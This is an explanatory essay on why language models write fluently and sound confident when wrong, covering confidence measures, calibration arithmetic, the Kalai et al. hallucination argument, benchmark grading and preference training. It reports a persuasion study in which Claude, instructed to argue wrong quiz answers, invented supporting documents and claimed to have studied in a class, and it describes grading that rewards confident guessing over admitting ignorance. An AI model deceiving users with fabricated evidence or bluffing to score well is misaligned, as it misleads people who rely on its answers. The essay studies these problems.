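# Why language models sound fluent and confident, and how this affects persuasion

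## What fluency, confidence and persuasion mean, and how they are measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, what text should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their prose is nearly always smooth and usually sounds assured, whether or not the content is right. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, also found them more persuasive in text chat than champion debaters. To find out whether the assured tone is connected to the persuasion, we need separate words for several things that people usually call "confidence".

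A language model can sound as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people were paid for correct quiz answers while they chatted with a partner who had private instructions to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. In some chats the partner was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the question was which country lies south-east of Australia, Claude correctly wrote "definitely New Zealand" and explained that Tasmania is only an Australian state. It was just as confident when it told another quiz taker that Darwin sailed on HMS Endeavour, that the Beagle was Captain Cook's ship, and that people mix the two up because Darwin wrote about beagles. It added, "i remember studying this in my history of science class", though it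 has never taken a class. In fact Darwin sailed on the Beagle and Cook on the Endeavour. A third quiz taker asked for documents to support the false claim that "Luther" was Martin Luther's first name, and Claude, in the same confident tone, cited a monastery registry in Erfurt and some early letters.

Claude did not make those errors out of ignorance, since the prompt gave it the correct answer and told it which way to argue. But models produce the same kind of text when nobody has asked them to mislead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a specific but wrong title and year. They also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates.

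### Five things that come apart

*Fluency* is how smooth, grammatical and well organised a text is, regardless of whether it is true. *Processing fluency* is a psychologist's term for how easy a text feels to read and take in, which readers can mistake for a sign of truth. A text can have one without the other, and the usual readability formulas can't show whether a fluent text feels easy to read. Liu and colleagues used a formula that estimates how many years of schooling a text demands, based on the length of its words and sentences. Claude's messages scored at about grade 8 and the human persuaders' at 3.5, so the formula rated Claude's messages as harder to read, even though they were more persuasive. But the formula is a poor measure of how easy a text feels to read, because a curt and badly spelt message also scores as easy.

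*Internal confidence* is the probability a model assigns to an answer. For a multiple-choice question, researchers take the model's probabilities for the tokens A, B, C and D (a token is a word or a piece of one) and rescale them to add up to 1. For open questions, which have no fixed options, they can ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, so seven matching answers out of ten give 0.7. They can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "true". DeepSeek-V3's internal confidence in Kalai's birthday was low on the agreement measure, at one in three, but each time it gave only a date, with no sign of doubt.

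In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tried to measure confidence in free-form answers by averaging the probabilities of all the words. They concluded that the average reflects fluency more than confidence. A likely reason is that a sentence in familiar phrasing consists mostly of predictable words, whatever name or date it contains.

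*Stated confidence* is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. Papers often call it verbalized confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it linguistic confidence and measure it as a score from 0 to 10. Across 30 models, the average correlation between that score and internal confidence on individual questions was 0.135, where 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none. Cues about attitude in the prompt, such as approval or criticism, could raise the stated scores without bringing them closer to the internal ones. Zhang and colleagues note that internal confidence is not ground truth either, since it can also be wrong about how often the model is right.

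*Certainty wording* is how sure ordinary prose sounds when nobody has asked for a statement of confidence. Linguists sort the relevant words into *hedges*, which weaken a claim ("maybe"), *boosters*, which strengthen it ("deeply"), and *maximisers*, which push it to the limit ("completely"). Liu and colleagues counted all three with published word lists. The method is easy to apply but rather crude. In the sample chats, Claude mostly expresses certainty with "definitely", which is on none of the lists, so "definitely New Zealand" counts as having no marker. The method also misses flat assertions, such as the false claim about HMS Endeavour, which sounds completely sure without using a maximiser.

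Certainty words are also hard to convert into numbers. According to studies reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), people use and understand "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. Terranova and colleagues therefore asked their raters for a lower and an upper bound on each phrase, and the English raters' ranges were on average 23 points wide. Wording can also stay much the same when accuracy drops sharply. In a March 2025 test described by Ulmer and colleagues, the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from snippets. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time and hedged in 7.5% of its responses.

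*Perceived confidence*, the last of the five, is how sure a reader believes the model to be. Terranova and colleagues measured it by asking how likely the AI seemed to consider its own answer correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) instead asked how likely the answer was to be correct, judging only from the model's explanation. A reader with expertise could answer those two questions very differently, but most participants in the second study had none, so they relied on the text. Longer explanations raised their estimates even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues illustrate the gap between model and reader with an invented case in which the model's internal confidence is 0.46 and the reader's is 0.95.

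### How developers turn a text predictor into an assistant

Language models are first trained to predict text, a stage called pretraining. At each point in an enormous body of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The result is a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text. If given a question, it may continue with five more questions, since lists of questions are common. The model becomes fluent at this stage because spelling, grammar and paragraph structure recur throughout the training text.

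Everything after that is *post-training*, which usually starts with example answers. Developers collect prompts with good replies, some from people and some from other models, and train the base model to predict those replies by the same next-token method. They also mark which text comes from the user and which from the assistant, so that the model learns to supply the assistant's part. The model learns the style of the replies as well as their content. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) note in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that models tuned this way tend to open with a word like "Certainly" or "Sure".

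In preference training, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which tends to score the preferred answer higher. The assistant then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. (A common variant, direct preference optimisation, trains the assistant on the pairs themselves, without a reward model.) The score covers the whole answer, so if the people comparing answers liked an assured tone, the reward model learns to give higher scores for that tone as well as for claims they judged correct.

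For some tasks, developers can replace the human judge with automatic grading. A program checks the model's answer to a sum against the key, or runs its code against a set of tests, and training then favours the attempts that passed. The simplest rule gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that most of the standard tests developers use to compare finished models follow the same rule.

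Post-training generally makes models more accurate, but in the measurements of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues it also worsened their calibration.

### Calibration, with a worked example

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model assigns 70% confidence to claims, about 70% of them are true. Suppose a model answers ten questions, states 90% confidence each time, and gets six right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. If it had stated 60% confidence each time and still got six right, the gap would be zero.

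Real models give a mixture of confidence levels, so researchers sort the answers into groups, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin they take the gap between average confidence and accuracy, ignoring its sign, and then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. This is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

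In the example, all ten answers fall into one bin, so the ECE equals the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. That gap is 0.30 when the stated confidence is 90% and 0 when it is 60%.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If six of ten answers are right and all are given at 90% confidence, the squared difference is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each right answer and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each wrong one, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.33. At 60% confidence, the squared differences are 0.16 and 0.36, and the score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) ÷ 10 = 0.24.

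The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term depends only on how uncertain the question is, and the second is a penalty for misreporting that is zero only when q equals p. With p at 0.6, the first term is 0.24. Stating 90% adds (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, which gives the 0.33 above.

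ECE has no such guarantee. A model can reach an ECE of zero by stating its average accuracy every time, which doesn't help the user decide which answers to doubt. Suppose one model states 60% confidence on all ten questions and gets six right. Another states 80% on five questions and gets four right, then states 40% on the other five and gets two right. Both have an ECE of zero, but the second has a Brier score of 0.20 instead of 0.24 because it states higher confidence on the group of answers that is more often right. Researchers call this ability discrimination. They often measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The first model scores 0.5 on that measure, the same as random guessing, and the second scores 0.71.

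Comparing expected calibration error (ECE) figures between papers is risky. Terranova and colleagues score the confidence a model assigns to the answer it chose, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues score the confidence it assigns to all four options, three of which are always wrong. The same model would get different numbers from the two methods.

Calibration also differs from *faithful expression*, which is wording whose certainty matches the model's internal confidence. Suppose a model writes "almost certainly" when its internal confidence is 0.9, but it is right only six times in ten. Its wording is faithful but poorly calibrated, so training it to choose its words more faithfully would not help a reader who takes "almost certainly" at face value.

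### Measuring persuasion

One standard way to measure persuasion is to have people rate a belief before and after an attempt to persuade them. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, people rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader that lasted a median of 14 minutes, and rated the stance again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings. The 4.6-point lead that AI held over elite debaters is the difference between AI's persuasive effect and the debaters'.

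The control group matters most where researchers select people for a strong belief. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied conversations in which an AI argues against a conspiracy theory that the participant has named. They kept only people who rated the theory at 50 or more out of 100. Some of those people will have rated it a little higher than they usually would, and their second rating would fall even if nothing had happened in between, an effect called regression to the mean. The second study therefore included a control group of 203 participants who chatted with the AI about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system. Any drop in this group's ratings is regression to the mean, and only the additional drop among people who discussed their conspiracy theory counts as persuasion.

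The other standard method counts how many people end up giving the persuader's answer, which Liu and colleagues call compliance. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, but there were only two options, and many people would have picked the favoured one anyway. A baseline group that took the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right. Accuracy was 82.4% when Claude argued for the correct answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. These differences of 12 and 15 points measure Claude's influence much better than the raw compliance rate does.

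The two methods can give different results for the same person. Someone who moves from 95 to 60 has shifted 35 points but still holds the original view, while someone who moves from 48 to 52 has switched sides after shifting only 4. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) records both the change in confidence and whether the persuader won the participant over. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) also measures switches and shifts separately, along with people's own reports of how much the AI influenced them.

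### When persuasion is unwarranted

None of these measures shows whether people should have changed their minds. *Unwarranted persuasion* is a change of belief larger than the reliability of the persuader's claims justifies. For example, a reader might have no idea which of two answers is right and consult an adviser who is right 60% of the time. If the reader can't check the arguments, the advice justifies raising their confidence in the adviser's answer from 50% to 60%. A reader who moves to 90% because the adviser sounded sure has moved 30 points too far, and is now overconfident in the same way as in the worked example.

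Unwarranted persuasion overlaps with manipulation but is not the same. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts manipulation, which undermines a person's reasoning, with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction and adds that researchers disagree about where the boundary is. Identifying unwarranted persuasion does not require judging motives or methods. A chatbot can cause it by giving an honest but mistaken answer in a confident tone.

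Good evidence for a true claim ought to change people's minds, sometimes by a lot, so a large shift towards a true claim is no cause for alarm in itself. Costello and colleagues varied their conspiracy conversations one feature at a time. They told participants about the AI's aim, framed the chat as a debate, halved the length of the replies, and cut the dialogue to a single message. The effect shrank substantially only when they instructed the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. A believer who gives up a false theory after reading accurate counterevidence has been persuaded about as much as the evidence deserves.

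But a true conclusion is not quite enough, because an adviser can argue for the right answer with invented documents, and a reader who believes them is right only by luck. In the quiz, chance decided on each question whether Claude would argue for the right answer or the wrong one, so its recommendation alone carried no information about which answer was correct. A quiz taker had good reason to change their mind only when an argument held up against something they already knew, such as a half-remembered map of the Tasman Sea.

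Policy opinions are harder to assess because they have no answer key. Researchers can still check how many of the persuader's claims are accurate and count how many claims the persuader makes in a conversation, a measure called *claim density*.

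## Why models answer fluently when they do not know

Pretraining scores a language model on the probability it gave to each actual next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, called log-loss or cross-entropy. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.01 for a token given a probability of 0.99, 0.69 for one given 0.5, and 4.6 for one given 0.01. Training lowers the average penalty, which does not depend on whether the text is true. When the training text contains a false sentence, the model lowers its penalty by predicting that sentence.

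Log-loss, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, so it penalizes overconfidence. Suppose the training text completes a phrase in three ways, 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. A model that assigns those probabilities has an average loss of 1.03. A model that assigns 0.98 to the most common completion and 0.01 to each of the others has an average loss of 2.31, because the other two occur half the time and each occurrence adds a loss of 4.6. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards probabilities that match the text, and the confident tone must come from something other than this objective.

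### Grammar repeats and birthdays do not

A plural subject takes a plural verb in nearly every English text, so training corrects the model on this point repeatedly, and the rule it learns also works in new sentences. If a woman's obituary ran once in a local paper, training corrects the model on her birthday only once, and no other birthday helps to predict it. The loss also counts every token equally, and only a few tokens in an ordinary sentence carry a rare fact. The rest depend on vocabulary, grammar and set phrases, so a model can get most of the way to a low average loss by learning how people write.

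Fluency was once difficult for language models too. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model cannot tell whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the previous two words are "out of" whether the subject is "she" or "he". If "she" and "he" are equally common, it must get at least half of these sentences wrong. Modern models use the whole passage, so they can find the pattern linking "she" to "her". Even a very good model cannot find a pattern for the date in the obituary, because there is none.

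### One year out of three

Imagine that a user asks when a small-town bridge opened. The model gives 1931 a probability of 0.5, 1929 a probability of 0.3 and 1934 a probability of 0.2. If the software prints the most likely option, the user reads "The bridge opened in 1931." The user would read the same sentence if the model had given 1931 a probability of 0.99. If the probabilities are well calibrated, an answer with a probability of 0.5 is wrong half the time, while one with a probability of 0.99 is wrong one time in a hundred.

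Chat software often picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities instead. Three conversations in ten would then give 1929, in an equally fluent sentence. Someone who asked three times would get the same year in every answer only 16% of the time (0.5³ + 0.3³ + 0.2³). Repeating the question would therefore usually reveal the model's uncertainty, but most people ask only once.

Once the model has written "1931", the year becomes part of the text it continues. The model is then more likely to add a clause about building a bridge in the early years of the Depression, which makes the paragraph more convincing without adding evidence for the date.

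### What the training text contributes

A model will write "probably" before a birth year only if "probably" is a likely word at that point, which depends heavily on the training text. Much of this text is edited prose, and people who write for publication tend to leave out what they don't know. An encyclopaedia editor who can't find a birth date usually leaves it out without saying so. As a result, a place or a date nearly always follows the words "was born in" in the training text.

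Researchers have counted the words and numbers people use to express certainty. Ulmer and colleagues found the number 100 very often in newspaper articles, which frequently quote people saying they are completely certain. The number 50 was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. They also review earlier counts, which found a heavily skewed use of numbers in the Pile, a large public training collection, and a preference for small and round numbers in a corpus of British English. A model that learned to write percentages from such text learned habits unrelated to how often its own answers are right.

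The words for certainty also vary by genre. Ulmer and colleagues ranked them by frequency in public text collections and in the answers of commercial models. The two rankings correlated moderately, between 0.33 and 0.53. For numbers the correlation was weaker, between 0.06 and 0.47. This evidence is suggestive at best, because developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't confirm that the models trained on these collections. Some of the resemblance may also only reflect which words are common in English generally.

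The example answers used in post-training may also push models toward confident wording. In three of the four public collections that Ulmer and colleagues checked, words that strengthen a claim outnumbered words that weaken it. In all but one collection, however, most markers of certainty or doubt were neutral or ambiguous, so the imbalance comes from a minority of them.

Generated text also lacks the hesitations of speech. People who are unsure of a date often slow down, say "um", or abandon a sentence, and a listener can take these as signs of doubt. Writers delete such things, so the finished text that models mainly learn from contains few of them. A standard model also does about as much computation for a token it gives a probability of 0.5 as for one it gives 0.99, so its words appear at much the same pace whether or not they are well founded.

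Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, are a partial exception. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went through the letters one at a time and reached the right answer, 1. Reasoning models' working can contain doubts and restarts, but the final answer is still polished prose.

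### Why text prediction produces errors even from clean text

Kalai and colleagues proved that cleaner training text, with more admissions of ignorance, would not solve the problem. In their idealised setting, a base model that fits the training text well still produces falsehoods, even though the text contains no errors and can contain plenty of "I don't know".

The proof compares writing with an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid. The task is to label statements as valid or as errors, when half of them come from the (error-free) training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the labeller. If there are |E| possible errors, we label a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues then show that

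error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in labelling − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, looks only at the statements that the model labels valid. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives them and their true share of the text.

Suppose a model is asked for the birthday of someone its training text never mentions, leaving aside the option of answering "I don't know". There is one valid date and there are 364 wrong ones. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so it labels every date an error. The only date it labels incorrectly is the true one, but that date makes up half of the test, so the labelling error rate is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 0.997. This matches the error rate of a model that picks a date at random, which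 is wrong 364 times in 365. For the capital of France, the model puts almost all its probability on Paris, so the labelling error is close to zero and the formula predicts no errors.

The term δ ties the errors to the training objective. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its probabilities would be very different from those of the text, so δ would be large. Log-loss pushes δ towards zero, because whenever δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of the statements above the cut-off up or down would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration. Calibration in this sense means matching the text. An assistant that declines to guess birthdays matches the text less closely, but its confidence in the answers it does give can still be accurate.

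Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many errors to expect on facts without a pattern. If you have read a thousand birthday notices, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once, Turing's estimate is that the next notice has about a 20% chance of concerning someone new to you. The facts that appear once are thus a guide to how many don't appear at all, and a model has to invent those. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem has correction terms, which I estimate at about two percentage points for a hundred million training examples, so the guaranteed rate would be nearer 18%, less δ.

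*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the argument, reports that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support this relationship. It also discusses a case that the relationship doesn't explain. Invented references are among the best-known errors of language models, even though books and articles are usually listed in many places, such as publishers' sites, CVs and other people's reference lists, so few of them should count as one-off facts. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a worse store of titles than a database. That is plausible, but it means that the count of one-off facts gives only a minimum error rate, and for some kinds of fact a very low one.

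### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

None of this makes errors inevitable in a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could move models toward admitting when they don't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this.

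In the bridge example, under one-or-zero grading, answering "1931" has an expected score of 0.5, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. On a thousand questions about birthdays it doesn't know, a model will get two or three points by guessing and none by admitting ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues give an example from two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini was more accurate, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −5. When the prompt told both models to make their best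 guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%. Its accuracy had been lower in the first comparison because it declined questions, some of which it could have guessed correctly.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". They include MMLU-Pro and GPQA (both multiple-choice), the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many fields. In the tenth, WildBench, another model rates answers to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair answer with factual errors gets a 5 or 6 and an unhelpful one gets a 3 or 4, so "I don't know" may well score below a partly invented answer. Model graders also sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct, which further rewards bluffing.

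### The penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

The remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. Choose a threshold t, and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and the pt terms cancel, leaving p > t.

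A wrong answer loses 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when t is 0.75, and 9 points when t is 0.9. (The 2025 preprint has 2 for the middle case, but the formula gives 3, as in the *Nature* version.) At the 0.75 threshold, if "1931" has a 0.5 probability of being correct, answering has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so the model should abstain. If the probability is 0.9, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6.

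Examiners have long used such penalties, for instance in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. If the model doesn't know the penalty, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on which penalty developers choose, and they can argue endlessly about which is fair. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can do well under all of them by abstaining more as the penalty rises.

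The experiment tested four leading models and a simple safeguard on SimpleQA. With the safeguard, a model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The scores below come from the ordinary version of the test, with no mention of grading in the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score if errors cost 1 | Same, with safeguard |
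|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but improved its score once errors were penalized. A developer who looks only at accuracy would drop it. When the prompt stated the rule, the safeguard helped at every penalty, including zero. But at zero the researchers used a different safeguard, which picked the better of the two answers and never abstained, so that result is less impressive than it sounds.

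Simply stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

A confidence threshold also does not affect how a model words the answers it still gives. With a threshold of 0.75, a model should answer whether its confidence is 0.76 or 0.99, and it can use the same unhedged sentence for both. Some researchers therefore include the model's stated confidence in the training reward.

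### Objections to the account

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that there is little new in Kalai and colleagues' central idea, that standard training and testing reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues largely concede the point and cite work from 1970 on error penalties. Their own contributions are the proof about pretraining and the case for changing the main benchmarks instead of adding special tests for hallucination.

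A more technical objection concerns what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) examines the framework that Kalai and Vempala used in 2024, in which the training source is the only standard of truth. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 proof avoids this by allowing any division of statements into valid ones and errors, but it must assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Real text contains many mistakes. Kalai and colleagues expect these to raise the error rate, which seems right, though the theorem does not cover that case.

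The argument about grading has weaker support than the argument about pretraining. It is easy to prove that guessing maximises a right-or-wrong score, but much harder to show that benchmark scores cause finished models to guess, since developers use the scores mainly to choose between data, methods and versions of a model. The SimpleQA experiment shows which safeguards would score well under each grading rule, but it did not compare the same model trained under two rules.

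Other pressures could produce the same behaviour. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of an AI company, calls language models "plausibility engines" in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*. He says that developers optimise for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, and that optimising for anything other than truth makes models less truthful. If so, fixing the benchmarks would remove only one pressure and leave others, such as human raters' preference for assured answers.

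Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) describes Anthropic's research on a model with an internal circuit that produces "I don't know" by default. A signal for familiar names switches the circuit off. Sometimes the signal fires for a familiar name when the model lacks the fact in question, and the model then makes something up. This account is compatible with the claim by Kalai and colleagues that models are "always in exam mode", since grading could affect how readily the signal fires. The fit is awkward, though, because the model did decline to answer about unfamiliar names. The circuit also helps explain why invented answers concern half-familiar people more than complete strangers.

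Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want the model to be, so a test that states the penalty for wrong answers differs from ordinary use. Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained leaves no place for a tentative answer such as "I would guess 1931", which is often the most useful thing to tell someone.

### Whether benchmarks and models have changed

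Some benchmarks now penalise errors. The best-known is AA-Omniscience, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, which asks hard factual questions in areas such as law, health and software. A model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, and abstaining does not change the score. This scoring rule corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in the terms used above.

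When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even leading models scored barely above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had a positive score, and that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest, at 13. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 67. The real improvement is probably larger than the rise from 13 to 67, because the October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores.

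Much of that gain came from greater knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, against 57% for GPT-5.5, the most accurate model in an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis. Its net score of 67 implies that it answers about another 12% incorrectly, which is more than half of the questions it does not get right. The scoring rule favours answering whenever the probability of being correct is above 0.5, so these attempts are not necessarily mistakes under that rule, but they leave the user with about one wrong answer for every six or seven right ones.

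Other models have moved much further towards abstaining. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not correct. The lowest rate in the earlier 2026 ranking was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. The lowest is now 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. A model that knows little can still do well on this measure by declining to answer nearly every question it would get wrong. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests a very small model, is third at 8%.

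Developers have started to use such scores too. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score that subtracts one point for each error, which Kalai and colleagues use as their example. The current version of a practical legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This reduces the incentive to invent material, although the invented work still scores no lower than a blank page.

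There has been less progress on the change Kalai and colleagues asked for, which was to build penalties for wrong answers into the main tests and state them in the question. Artificial Analysis still lists MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, multiple-choice tests that reward guessing, alongside AA-Omniscience. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field reported in 2025 that hallucination benchmarks were struggling to gain adoption. The next edition, the *AI Index Report 2026*, includes AA-Omniscience in its chapter on responsible AI, under factuality and truthfulness.

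## How training on human preferences makes models sound surer

Developers can grade answers as right or wrong only when there is an answer key. For most of what people ask a chatbot, such as advice, explanations and summaries, they rely on reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. If those people mildly dislike hedged answers, this process can give the chatbot a strong tendency to avoid hedging.

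### How a 55% preference becomes an 88% habit

The reward model gives each answer a single number, its reward r. The usual assumption is that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the logistic function of the difference. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the rewards until the formula fits people's recorded choices as closely as possible.

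Suppose raters compare "The bridge opened in 1931" with "I think the bridge opened in 1931", and 55 out of 100 pick the first. The formula fits those choices when the plain answer leads by ln(55/45), or 0.20. That is a small lead, but an assistant trained only to maximise reward would give the plain answer every time, because 0.20 more is still more. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, make the same point with a 51% majority. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.)

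Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. If β is the strength of the penalty, training aims for an assistant in which

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

If a model wrote the plain and hedged versions equally often before this training, training with β at 1 makes it write the plain version 55% of the time, which is how often the raters would choose it. With β at 0.1, it writes the plain version 88% of the time.

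Even with β at 1, the trained model matches the raters' preferences only if the starting model was equally likely to write either version. A model that already wrote the plain version 80% of the time would write it 83% of the time after training. When Xiao and colleagues drew two random responses to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B, the starting model often gave one of them nearly all of their combined probability. The less likely response then has almost no chance after training either, however many raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues call this *preference collapse*, and it can happen even if the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly.

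Preference training probably affects a model's tone more consistently than its factual accuracy. Comparing two answers about one bridge teaches the reward model little about other bridges, but "I think" can appear in an answer to any question, so thousands of comparisons can shift the phrase's score in the same direction. Raters also notice a hedge immediately, while checking a date takes some effort.

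### A bias against doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, for bias in how it scores expressions of certainty and uncertainty. They paired questions about capital cities with the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's", and recorded the rewards. Plain statements averaged 4.03, those with a strengthener such as "I'm certain" averaged 0.82, and those with a weakener such as "maybe" averaged −1.86.

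In the logistic formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and weakened statements means that a rater would pick the plain one 99.7% of the time. Real raters' preference was much weaker. Zhou and colleagues checked the four preference datasets behind the reward model and found weakeners in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose weakened texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. The size of the bias is therefore less certain than its direction, because the reward model may have exaggerated the raters' dislike of weakeners or given odd scores to replies that stopped before giving an answer.

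The raters preferred plain assertion to both doubt and emphasis. They picked plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones, and strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). DeVilling (2025) goes further in *The Polite Liar*, claiming that preference training, by its structure, rewards confident fluency whether or not the answer is true. He is right that raters can reward a polished answer they haven't checked, but he offers no new data, and raters who recognise a false answer can still reject it.

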